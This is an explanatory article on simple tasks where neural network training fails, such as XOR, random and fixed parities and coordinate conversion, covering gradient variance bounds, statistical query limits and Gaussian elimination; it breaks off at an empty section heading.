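# Simple Tasks on Which Deep Learning Fails, and Why

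## What does it mean for a deep network to fail at a simple task?

Deep learning means training neural networks with several layers, usually by gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors on a set of examples. It works well on images, speech and text, but it can fail on tasks that look trivial. For example, a network may never learn to tell whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones, or may have trouble marking the pixel whose coordinates it receives as input, even though a person could write by hand the weights of a small network that does either task. These cases are useful to researchers because they are small enough to analyse mathematically, and because the same causes could be slowing or spoiling training on larger problems, where they are much harder to isolate.

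### Networks and training

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a fixed function, the activation. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so negative sums become zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Strictly, a deep network has several hidden layers, though some of the best-known failures occur in networks with only one. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, applies the same small grid of weights (a filter) at every position in the image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere.

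Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The rule that labels the data, and that training should recover, is the target function. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope and repeats:

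w ← w − η ∇F(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, F for the loss and η for the step size. Ideally, each step uses the population gradient, which averages over the whole data distribution. Computing it usually takes too much work, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. The weights start as small random numbers (random initialisation), so two runs of the same program can end with different weights.

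A side effect of ReLU matters for some of the failures. When z is negative, the unit outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and the example has no influence on them. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for some data point, training has no gradient with which to fit that point. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) calls this a blind spot.

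### XOR and the perceptron

The classic small example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the smallest interesting case of parity, the function that computes whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is even or odd.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied which patterns a simple voting machine can recognise. Their perceptron first applies a set of fixed tests, which they call partial predicates, to the input X. Each test returns 0 or 1. The perceptron then takes a weighted vote, returning 1 if α₁φ₁(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ and 0 otherwise, where the φs are the tests, the αs are their weights and θ is a threshold. Only the weights and the threshold can vary.

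Suppose that each test looks at a single bit, and let the two weights be a and b. The input (0,0) must give 0, so θ cannot be negative. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must each give 1, so a > θ and b > θ. But then a + b > 2θ ≥ θ, so the machine outputs 1 on (1,1), where the right answer is 0. No weights compute XOR, so no training procedure can find them. Geometrically, no straight line separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1). Of the sixteen functions of two bits, only XOR and its negation cannot be separated by a line.

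The book also proves limits for inputs larger than two bits. A perceptron's order is the largest number of input points on which any one of its tests depends, and computing the parity of all the points requires a test that depends on every one of them. Another theorem concerns connectedness, meaning whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. Suppose that each test covers only a region of limited diameter, and take a disconnected figure much longer than that. Minsky and Papert choose the figure so that redrawing either end alone connects it, but redrawing both leaves it in two pieces. If the perceptron correctly classifies the original figure and the two with one end redrawn, then redrawing the left end must increase the contribution of the tests near that end by enough to push the total over the threshold. The same is true of the right end. No test covers both ends, so redrawing both adds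 the two increases together. The total is then higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the disconnected figure as connected. The argument is the same as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two bits.

*Perceptrons* has a reputation for having ended early neural network research. In *Foreword*, written for a reissue of the book, Bottou (2017) considers it the wrong question to ask whether it did, and finds it more interesting to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that the research of the time was missing. The connectedness proof establishes a limit on what one class of machine can compute, whatever its weights, so it has nothing to do with learning, as Minsky and Papert point out.

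For XOR, one hidden layer removes the limit. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, give a solution with two ReLU units, which in its simplest form is:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
answer 1 if h₁ + h₂ − ½ > 0

When the bits are equal, both units output 0 and so does the network. When they differ, one unit outputs 1 and so does the network.

### Three ways to fail

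A network's expressivity is the range of functions it can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. The single-layer perceptron fails at XOR because no setting of its weights computes it. The two-unit network has a setting that does, but training often does not find it.

Frankle and Carbin trained that small network 1,000 times from random starting weights. Only 49.1% of the runs found a correct boundary between the two classes, and 17.6% reached zero loss. With ten hidden units instead of two, those rates rose to 98.5% and 92.9%. Two units are enough to compute the answer, so the extra units improved the search for it. Świrszcz and colleagues report the same pattern with lower numbers. Plain gradient descent solved XOR in 23% of their runs with two ReLU units and in 89% with seven. The two experiments probably differ in their starting weights and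 in what they count as success, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The activation also matters. Świrszcz and colleagues got a success rate of 90% with two sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped activation instead of the ReLU's sharp corner.

Training also counts as a failure when it is too slow. An experimenter who stops after a fixed number of steps often cannot tell whether the network would never have learned the task or just needed a thousand times as many steps. Theory can sometimes help by giving a lower bound on the number of steps needed.

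A network can also fit all its training examples and still give wrong answers on new inputs. For example, XOR is the product x₁x₂ when the two bits are written as +1 and −1. If x₁ is +1 in every training example, then x₁x₂ equals x₂ on that data. A network that has learned to output x₂ has zero training loss but is wrong on every input where x₁ = −1.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied which of the many functions that fit such data a network learns (*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, 2023). They found that it tends to learn roughly the one that multiplies together as few bits as possible, here x₂. They proved this for some simple models, including random features models, in which the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output layer learns. In experiments, they saw the same tendency in Transformers, the architecture behind most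 language models. Very large step sizes and some other architectures weakened it.

It is debatable how far a case like this counts as the network's failure. Nothing in the data favours x₁x₂ over x₂, and Abbe and colleagues accept that no algorithm can get the unseen part right without some reason to prefer the right answer. A failure to generalise is more telling when people would extrapolate correctly from the same examples.

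Learning theory similarly divides error into approximation error (the model is not rich enough), optimisation error (training does not find the best weights) and estimation error (the training set is too poor). The match is close but not exact, because estimation error normally concerns new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs. Several of the later cases involve out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs of a different kind from those used in training. In these cases, more data of the original kind may not help at all.

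### When a failure is surprising

A deep network's failure at a task is surprising when the task is easy for people or for some other algorithm, and a small network can provably perform it. A failure to predict coin tosses, by contrast, is not interesting.

Parity over many bits meets both conditions. Each labelled example amounts to a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so if the labels contain no errors, a computer can recover the chosen subset of bits by ordinary elimination, from not many more examples than there are bits. As for the small network, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, construct one with a single hidden layer. Let s be the number of ones in the chosen subset. For a given even number 2i, take three ReLU units:

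max(0, s − 2i + ½) − 2 max(0, s − 2i) + max(0, s − 2i − ½)

This combination equals ½ when s = 2i and 0 at every other whole number. Adding one such triple for each even number gives a network that outputs ½ when the count is even and 0 when it is odd. This takes slightly more than 3d/2 hidden units for d input bits, or about 50 when d is 30. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with 10d hidden units, or 300 for 30 bits, on parities of randomly chosen subsets of the bits. At around 30 bits, the network's accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

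### The cases

Random parities are one of four families of simple problems in the 2017 paper, each with its own experiment and explanation. In another, the input is a tuple of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and the label is the parity of the k directions. A network trained only on that final label learns the task for one or two images but fails for three or more, while separate labels for each image make the task easy. The failures in the other two families are milder. In one, a network must recover the bends in a piecewise linear curve from a list of its values, which gradient descent does eventually but very slowly. The other puts a staircase function at the network's output. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes, but a different update rule solves the problem quickly. A common explanation for training failures had been that gradient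 descent gets stuck, either in a local minimum (a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall) or near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the failures in their experiments do not seem to come from either.

Local minima do cause trouble elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017) gave a computer-assisted proof in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that bad local minima can exist even when the labels come from another network of the same form and size. In their experiments, training often ended in such minima, but adding a few units made this much rarer.

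Other cases come from cellular automata and vision. One task is to predict the next grid in the Game of Life, where a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. In coordinate conversion, a convolutional network must turn an (x, y) position into an image with that pixel lit. In same-different tasks, a network must judge whether two shapes in an image match. The proposed causes in the table vary considerably in how well established they are. A theorem supports the one for random parities, while researchers still have rival explanations for same-different judgement.

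| Task | What fails | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of a randomly chosen subset of bits | Accuracy stays at chance at around 30 bits | The population gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the target |
| Parity of line directions in k images | Training on the final answer alone fails from k = 3 | Low signal-to-noise ratio: the useful part of the gradient estimate is tiny beside its random fluctuation |
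| Recovering the bends in a piecewise linear curve | Training is very slow and inaccurate at the bends | Large condition number: the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others |
| Learning through a staircase function | Plain gradient descent makes no progress | The gradient is zero almost everywhere |
| XOR, or imitating a small ReLU network, with just enough units | Many runs settle on a wrong answer | Bad local minima, which extra units make rarer |
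| Predicting the next step of the Game of Life | Networks just large enough for the rule rarely learn it | Few random starting points lead to a solution |
| Turning coordinates into a pixel | Convolutional networks learn slowly and do badly at positions left out of training | Translation equivariance: shifting the input only shifts the output, so filters lack information about absolute position |
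| Judging whether two shapes are the same | Some versions of the task defeat training, and success may not carry over to new kinds of shape | Disputed: the architecture, or what the network learned beforehand |

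## Why does gradient descent fail to find a randomly chosen parity?

To set up the random-parity experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw a hidden string v of d random bits. The ones in v mark the positions that count. Each input x is another uniformly random string of d bits, and its label is

h(x) = (−1)^(v·x)

where v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … is the number of ones at the marked positions. The label is +1 when that number is even and −1 when it is odd. Training adjusts the output p(x) of the network, which has 10d hidden units, to minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − p(x)h(x)). This loss reaches zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

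The network learns short parities, but its accuracy after a fixed number of iterations drops as d grows, reaching chance at around 30 bits. The labels contain no errors and the network is wide enough to express parities, so the failure isn't due to label noise or limited expressivity.

With a small fixed training set, a network can instead memorise the labels without learning any of the rule. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, generated 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability ½, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

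### No partial credit

The explanation starts from a property of parities. Two functions with values ±1 are uncorrelated when their product averages to zero over the inputs, which means that they agree on exactly half of them. With two bits there are four parities, one for each subset:

| Input | No bits | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Both bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
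| 10 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Multiplying the columns for "bit 1" and "both bits" row by row gives +1, −1, +1 and −1, which sum to zero. The same happens with any other pair of columns.

For any d, the product of two different parities is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The bits that both parities use cancel in the product, which leaves the parity of the bits that only one of them uses. Because the two subsets differ, there is at least one such bit. Flipping that bit changes the sign of the product, so the inputs split into pairs with one +1 and one −1 in each.

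Parity is unusual among learning problems because getting most of the hidden subset right does not improve accuracy. Suppose the subset has 15 bits and a network computes the parity of 14 of them. It is right on exactly half the inputs, which is no better than random guessing and the same accuracy as a network that has all 15 bits wrong.

### A bound on the gradient

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this property into a theorem about gradients. Let H be a finite set of candidate targets and |H| the number of them. For each candidate h, let F_h(w) be the loss at weights w, averaged over all inputs, when h supplies the labels. Its gradient ∇F_h(w) is the population gradient. Now hold w still, draw h at random from H, and ask how much the population gradient changes with h. The gradient variance over targets is

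Var(w) = average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − m(w)‖²

where m(w) is the average of ∇F_h(w) over all the candidates and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is different from the variance that SGD has to cope with, which comes from estimating a gradient on a small batch. Here every gradient is exact, and only the target varies.

The theorem needs three conditions:

- Any two different candidates are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of at most 1. For parities it is exactly 1.
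- Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output p(x) with respect to the weights. Its mean squared length over the inputs is at most G². The number G measures how strongly the output responds to the weights at w, and does not depend on the target.
- The loss is either the squared loss ½(p − h)² or, for ±1 labels, a function of the product p·h whose slope is never steeper than 1. The hinge loss is of the second kind.

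Then

Var(w) ≤ G² / |H|.

The proof for the squared loss is short. Write E for an average over the inputs. Differentiating the loss gives

∇F_h(w) = E[(p − h)g] = E[p g] − E[h g].

The first term, E[p g], is the same for every target. Only E[h g] depends on h.

The variance measures distances from the mean m(w). The mean of a set of points is the place from which their average squared distance is smallest, so measuring from any other fixed place gives at least as large a number. Measuring from E[p g] gives

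Var(w) ≤ average over h of ‖E[h g]‖².

Next, look at a single weight, the j-th, and the corresponding component g_j(x) of the output's gradient. For each candidate, let c_h = E[h g_j], the correlation between the candidate and this component. These correlations cannot all be large. To see why, subtract from g_j the part that lies along each candidate, and average the square of what is left:

0 ≤ E[(g_j − Σ c_h h)²] = E[g_j²] − 2Σ c_h² + Σ c_h² = E[g_j²] − Σ c_h².

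The sums run over all candidates. When you expand the square, every product of two different candidates averages to zero because they are uncorrelated, and the remaining terms simplify because E[h²] = 1. (If E[h²] is below 1, the right-hand side only gets smaller.) So Σ c_h² ≤ E[g_j²]. This is Bessel's inequality, a relative of Pythagoras' theorem. Geometrically, an arrow of fixed length cannot point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once.

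Dividing by |H| turns the sum over candidates into an average, which is at most E[g_j²]/|H|. Summing this bound over all the weights gives E[‖g‖²]/|H|, which is at most G²/|H|, and this completes the proof.

The experiment used the hinge loss, which takes one more step. Write the loss as r(p·h), with r′ for the slope of r. Its gradient on one example is h r′(hp) g. Because h is either +1 or −1, this equals

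½[r′(p) − r′(−p)] g + ½h[r′(p) + r′(−p)] g.

The first half again does not involve the target. In the second half, h multiplies a vector at most as long as g, because the slopes are at most 1 in size. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

### What the bound means at 30 bits

Thirty bits have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 subsets, so the variance is at most G²/2³⁰. Its square root, the typical shift in the gradient when the target changes, is at most G/32,768. The bound is G/32 at 10 bits and G/1,024 at 20. At 48 bits it is about G/17,000,000, close to the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. This fits the experiment, where training worked at small d and failed as d grew.

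By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one subset in 10,000 can shift the gradient by more than about G/328, a hundred times the typical amount. The exceptions tend to be subsets with very few bits, which are a separate and easier problem. Of the billion subsets of 30 bits, only 4,526 have three bits or fewer.

The gradient itself need not be small. For the squared loss, the part common to all parities, E[p g], is the gradient of ½E[p²], so it drives the network's output towards zero. Zero is the best prediction when nothing is known about which parity is the target, and gradient descent moves towards it in almost the same way for every target.

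The problem is even worse for SGD, which only estimates the population gradient. Early in training, an estimate from a batch of B examples fluctuates by roughly G/√B. Reducing that fluctuation to G/32,768 would take a batch of about a billion examples, which is as many as there are different inputs.

The proof uses no property of the network except G, so it applies to any architecture. The usual remedy of using a bigger network therefore doesn't work. More layers or units would help only if they raised G exponentially, and a larger G increases the random fluctuations in the same proportion.

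The theorem is also limited to a single point w, fixed before the target is drawn. During training, the weights depend on the examples and therefore on the target, so an uninformative gradient at each fixed point does not prove that SGD fails. Abbe and Sandon claim that SGD can learn parities from carefully constructed starting weights. The target must be random, because a programmer who knew the subset in advance could write it into the network.

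### Linear functions inside a periodic one

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that the difficulty extends beyond strings of bits to smooth, real-valued data.

Because (−1)ⁿ equals cos(πn) for whole numbers n, a parity applies a periodic function, cos(πn), to a linear function, v·x. Shamir considers targets of the same form, ψ(u·x), where x is now a vector of real numbers and u is a hidden vector of length 2r pointing in a random direction. The function ψ has period 1 and takes values between −1 and 1, so moving x one unit in the direction of u takes the target through 2r complete cycles. If ψ consists of straight pieces, like a zigzag, a small ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute ψ(u·x) exactly on any bounded region.

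The inputs can come from any smooth distribution, meaning that if we break the square root of its probability density down into waves, those that oscillate faster than about r contribute almost nothing. The density then has no ripples as fine as the target's. Gaussian distributions with enough spread meet this condition, as do mixtures of them. For such mixtures, the variance of the gradient across targets shrinks exponentially in the smaller of d and r². A target is hard in this way only if it oscillates quickly and there are many dimensions, which give u many possible directions.

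The proof resembles the one for parities. The target, multiplied by the square root of the input density, breaks down into waves whose frequencies cluster tightly around whole multiples of u. The derivative of the network's output with respect to a given weight is a fixed function, and its total size across all frequencies is limited. When the direction of u is random, the clusters could be almost anywhere, so the derivative nearly always overlaps with them very little.

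One case can be worked out in full. Let the inputs have a standard Gaussian distribution, let the target be cos(2πu·x), and let the model be cos(2πw·x), so that training only has to find u. Except near the origin and near −u, which is an equally good answer because the cosine is symmetric, the mean squared error is almost exactly

1 − e^(−2π²‖w − u‖²).

Half a unit away from u, the loss is only 0.7% below its plateau, and one unit away it is only about three parts in a billion below. Shamir plots this loss in two dimensions for u = (2, 2) and finds only three points with zero gradient: a maximum at the origin and the two correct answers. The surface has no bad local minima or saddle points where gradient descent could get stuck, but it is nearly flat almost everywhere, and in high dimensions a random start almost certainly lands on the flat part. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length would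 produce bigger steps, but their direction would be right only if the computer calculated the gradient with extreme precision.

Shamir also extends the bound from a single point to a whole training run, for methods that receive each gradient with an error of up to ε. This error allows the method to be given the average gradient over all targets whenever that average is within ε of the true gradient. While this holds at every step, training follows a path that is the same for every target. If V is the bound on the gradient variance, then by Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average is more than ε from the true gradient at a given point on the path is at most V/ε². With ε set to the cube root of V, that chance is at most ε. Over T steps, the chance that the target ever affects training is at most Tε. So if T is no more than q/ε, then with probability at least 1 − q the final network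 does not depend on the target.

The same reasoning works for parities, where V = 1/2^d if G = 1. The guarantee is weak at 30 bits, where ε is about 1/1,000 and the argument covers around 500 steps if we accept even odds (q = ½). At 90 bits it covers more than 500 million steps, even with gradients accurate to one part in a billion. The theory is therefore strongest for long inputs, but the experiment shows that gradient descent already has trouble on shorter inputs than the guarantee would suggest.

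*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, periodic targets with slightly noisy labels are hard to learn for every polynomial-time algorithm, not just gradient-based ones.

### Statistical queries

Well before deep learning became popular, researchers knew that parities are hard to learn from averages. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, studied learners that never see individual examples. Instead, the learner picks a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a tolerance τ, and an oracle returns the probability that a random example has this property, with an error of at most τ. Anyone with real data can imitate the oracle by counting how often the property holds among roughly 1/τ² examples. An efficient learner may make only a polynomial number of queries,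 and τ must be at least one over a polynomial.

Kearns wanted a general way to learn from data with wrong labels. He proved that if a learner can efficiently learn a class of functions from statistical queries, it can also learn that class efficiently when a random fraction of the labels is wrong, even if that fraction is close to one half. Nearly every class of functions known to be learnable could be learned from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parities.

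Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and the learner asks how often the label equals the first bit. The answer is 1 if the hidden subset consists of the first bit alone and exactly ½ for every other subset, so the query tests only one of the 2^d candidates. Other queries do not do much better. Kearns proves that when the parity is random, the variance of the true answer to any query is at most 1/2^(d+2). At 30 bits, the answer typically differs from its average by no more than 1/65,536. An oracle can therefore give the average answer every time and still be within the tolerance for almost every parity, which leaves the learner unable to tell those parities apart.

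It is also possible to count how many queries are necessary. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, one query can noticeably test only about 1/τ² of the parities. This is Bessel's inequality again: if the squares of the correlations add up to at most 1, then no more than 1/τ² of the correlations can be as large as τ. Covering all 2^d candidates therefore takes about 2^d·τ² queries. (If the learner knows that the subset has only k bits, the number of candidates falls to roughly d^k, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the correspondingly weaker bound.)

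*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) showed that this counting argument applies to any class of functions. If the number of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class grows faster than any polynomial, so does the number of queries needed to learn it. Some polynomial-time method does at least slightly better than chance if that number grows only polynomially. Parities are an extreme case, but other classes are also hard to learn because they contain many parities. For example, a decision tree with n nodes can compute the parity of about log n bits, and there are enough ways to choose those bits that statistical queries cannot learn decision trees efficiently.

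Gradient descent fits this framework because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients on single examples:

∇F(w) = E[∇ℓ(w; x, y)]

where ℓ is the loss on one example with input x and label y. Each component of the gradient is an average over the data, so after rescaling it is the answer to a statistical query. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015), in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, use this observation to run standard gradient methods with statistical queries alone. Their guarantees of reaching a good solution are for convex losses, but the observation holds for neural networks too. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, combine it with Kearns's theorem: if we model gradient descent as a statistical query algorithm, it cannot learn the class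 of parities in polynomially many steps.

The statistical query bound covers more algorithms than the theorem on gradient variance, since the learner can ask for any average, not just gradients. Like that theorem, it applies only when the target is unknown. It guarantees that each algorithm fails on some parity, but, as *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out, it cannot explain why training fails on one particular parity.

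### What Gaussian elimination does differently

Elimination finds the hidden subset easily because it works on individual examples. With the labels written as 0 and 1 again, suppose that d = 3 and the examples give these equations modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0) for the bits of v:

- input 110, label 1, so v₁ + v₂ = 1
- input 011, label 1, so v₂ + v₃ = 1
- input 111, label 0, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves v₃ = 1. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3.

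Gaussian elimination does this for any d, using on the order of d³ operations. With 30 bits and 40 random examples, a given wrong subset matches all the labels with probability 1/2⁴⁰. There are about 2³⁰ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them matches all the labels is less than one in a thousand. Forty examples are therefore enough for elimination, whereas a gradient estimate would need a batch of around a billion to show the target's influence.

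Gaussian elimination succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly. The sum of two inputs, modulo 2, is a new input whose label is the sum of their labels, so the algorithm can build whatever inputs are required. An average over the whole distribution does not preserve these combinations. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) uses parities to show that learning from examples is strictly more powerful than learning from statistical queries.

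This power depends on having correct labels. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the sum of s labels is then correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ρ)^s.

To isolate one bit of v, Gaussian elimination typically adds up about half of d labels. With 30 bits and 10% of the labels wrong, it adds about 15 labels, and the result is right only 51.8% of the time. With 100 bits, the advantage over guessing falls below one part in 100,000. At 30 bits, one could still find v by repeating the elimination on fresh batches of 30 examples and checking each answer on further data, because each batch has a 4% chance of containing no errors. At 200 bits, the chance that a batch of 200 examples contains no errors is less than one in a billion.

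Blum, Kalai and Wasserman limit the buildup of noise by adding fewer examples together. Their algorithm collects far more examples than elimination needs and groups those that agree on a whole block of bits. Adding two examples from the same group clears the entire block, whereas ordinary elimination clears one bit at a time. For d bits, this takes 2^O(d/log d) time and data, only slightly better than trying all 2^d subsets. This was still enough to give the first example of a class that is learnable from noisy labels but not from statistical queries. The class consists of parities that depend only on the first k bits of a long input, where k is a little more than the logarithm of the input's length.

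Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent fails on random parities when each gradient step includes exponentially small random noise. The same amount of noise in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination, because rounding each label to the nearest whole number would remove it.

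## Is one fixed parity as hard to learn as a random one?

The bound on gradient variance does not cover the path SGD takes with small batches, and it is trivially true when there is only one possible target. Yet standard networks also fail to learn the full parity (the parity of all d bits), even though it is a single function known in advance.

### SGD can learn random parities from a contrived start

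Small batches matter because the gradient on a single example contains much more information than an average over many examples. Take a linear model p = w·x + b with all its weights at zero, bits and labels written as ±1, and the squared loss ½(p − y)². On one example, the gradient is −y·xᵢ for the i-th weight and −y for the bias. The bias component gives the label, and the other components then give every bit of the input. For any parity of two or more bits, every component averages to zero over all inputs, so the average gradient contains none of this information.

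Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, use this difference to prove a general theorem. If some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD with one example per step can reach almost the same accuracy on some polynomial-size network whose starting weights do not depend on the target. Gaussian elimination is such an algorithm for random parities, so SGD can learn them on such a network.

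The proof constructs a computer inside the network. The activation function equals 2 for sums above 3/2 and −2 for sums below −3/2, and rises smoothly in between. A unit with this activation can act as a logic gate. For example, it can compute "and" by adding two inputs of ±2 and subtracting 2, which gives 2 if both inputs are positive and −2 or −6 otherwise. These sums always fall where the activation is flat and the gradient is zero, so training never changes the gates. Other weights serve as memory, each storing one bit in its sign. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that one gradient step after a wrong answer exactly reverses the sign, and the gates control which of these weights have a nonzero gradient.

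A correct answer produces no gradient, so the network can store something only when its output is wrong. It takes a random bit as a guess at the label, prepares to store the input with that guess, and outputs the opposite bit. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the gradient step writes the example into memory. Otherwise nothing changes and the example is lost. To learn a parity, the network collects examples until every possible input is a sum, modulo 2, of stored inputs. It can then label any new input by adding, modulo 2, the labels of the stored inputs that sum to it. For 30-bit inputs, the stored examples take up 930 bits of memory, and filling it takes about 60 examples.

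Training such a network has no practical use, since one could run Gaussian elimination directly. The theorem matters because it rules out any proof that SGD fails on random parities for every choice of network and starting weights. The construction still works when every step adds noise of inverse-polynomial size to the weights, while exponentially small noise is enough to make gradient descent on the full population fail, so noise alone does not explain the difference between the two methods.

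### Batch size and precision

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when larger batches take this power away. In their model, SGD averages the gradient over b examples, with each component limited to between −1 and 1, and then rounds the result to a multiple of ρ. Two conditions cover most cases:

- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.
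- If bρ² exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps multiplied by the number of weights, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm, so it cannot learn random parities efficiently.

For batch sizes between these limits, the answer is unknown.

The first condition comes from counting. One example changes the average of b yes-or-no values by 1/b, so if the rounding is finer than that, the average gives an exact count. Abbe and colleagues use such counts to extract a single example from large batches. Their procedure starts with an empty prefix. In each new batch, it counts the examples that begin with the prefix and, for every later position, how many of those have a 1 there. If exactly one example matches, the counts are its remaining bits. If several match, the procedure adds a 0 or a 1 to the prefix, with probabilities proportional to the counts. If none match,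 it tries another batch. The average number of batches per extracted example grows only linearly with input length. All the counts in a round must come from the same batch, which is possible with a gradient that has many components.

Under the second condition, a batch average fluctuates randomly by roughly 1/√b, which is much smaller than the rounding error. The rounded gradient then provides no more information than the population average with a similar error.

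A rounding step of 2⁻²⁴, about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, satisfies the first condition for batches of up to two million examples. With a step of 1/256, the batch must be smaller than 32. So ordinary training often has enough precision in principle, but it doesn't use a network designed to exploit it. This construction extracts its data from the same random fluctuation that swamps the signal in an ordinary network.

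### Symmetry explains some fixed parities

Statistical query bounds do not apply to a single known function, because an algorithm can output that function without making any queries. So they cannot explain Abbe and Sandon's earlier experiment with black squares on a grid, where the target was the full parity.

Symmetry extends the earlier argument to some fixed parities. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the network initially treats all input positions alike, so learning the parity of one particular set of 15 bits out of 30 is exactly as hard as learning the parity of a random set of 15. There are 155,117,520 such sets, and their parities are uncorrelated, so the earlier argument applies. But there are only 30 sets of 29 bits, and only one set of all 30. The argument therefore doesn't show that the full parity is hard to learn, although in practice it is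 no easier than parities of fewer bits.

### A theorem for one fixed parity

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir prove a result that covers the full parity. Bits are again ±1, the target p(x) is the product of k chosen bits, and the network has one hidden layer of n ReLU units:

N(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Such a network can compute the target exactly with k + 1 units. The loss is the correlation loss, F = −E[N(x)p(x)], which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that outputs the parity. Training uses noisy gradient descent on the population gradient:

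θ ← θ − η∇F(θ) − ξ

Here θ stands for all the weights and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each weight. The starting weights come from the same Gaussian distribution. Suppose that d ≥ 30 and

k ≥ 72 · max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))}.

Then after T steps the size of F is below e^(−k/18), with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) · e^(−k/18).

The network therefore remains almost uncorrelated with the parity unless the number of steps, or one of the other quantities, is exponential in k.

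The gradient for the weights of one hidden unit is −uⱼ times the average of p(x)·x over the inputs that switch the unit on. Without the factors uⱼ and x, and with no bias, this leaves

c(w) = E[p(x) · 1(w·x > 0)],

where 1(w·x > 0) is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This correlation between a parity and a threshold function is called a Fourier coefficient of the threshold function. It compares the even and odd inputs on one side of a plane. When all the weights are equal, the two do not cancel. With three bits, the positive side contains one input whose product is +1 and three whose product is −1, so c = −2/8 = −¼. At 101 bits c still has a size of about 0.04. For Gaussian weights, however, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average of c(w)² is below 6e^(−k/4).

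To prove this, they write the square as an average over two independent inputs x and y, and average over w first. The probability that a random w puts both inputs on its positive side depends only on the angle between them. It equals

¼ + arcsin(x·y/d)/(2π).

They expand this as a power series in x·y/d. The factor p(x)p(y) is the product of k different terms xᵢyᵢ. No power of x·y below the k-th can contain all k terms, so the lower powers average to zero. The remaining powers have an exponentially small sum.

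Even if the gradient is small at most points, training could still reach a point where it is large, such as one with equal weights on the target bits. Shoshani and Shamir therefore compare training with a random walk in which only the noise moves the weights. The term η√T/(2σ) in the probability accounts for the accumulated effect of the small gradients. The rest accounts for the chance that the random walk reaches a point with a large gradient or happens to end at weights that correlate with the parity.

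### How many bits the theorem needs

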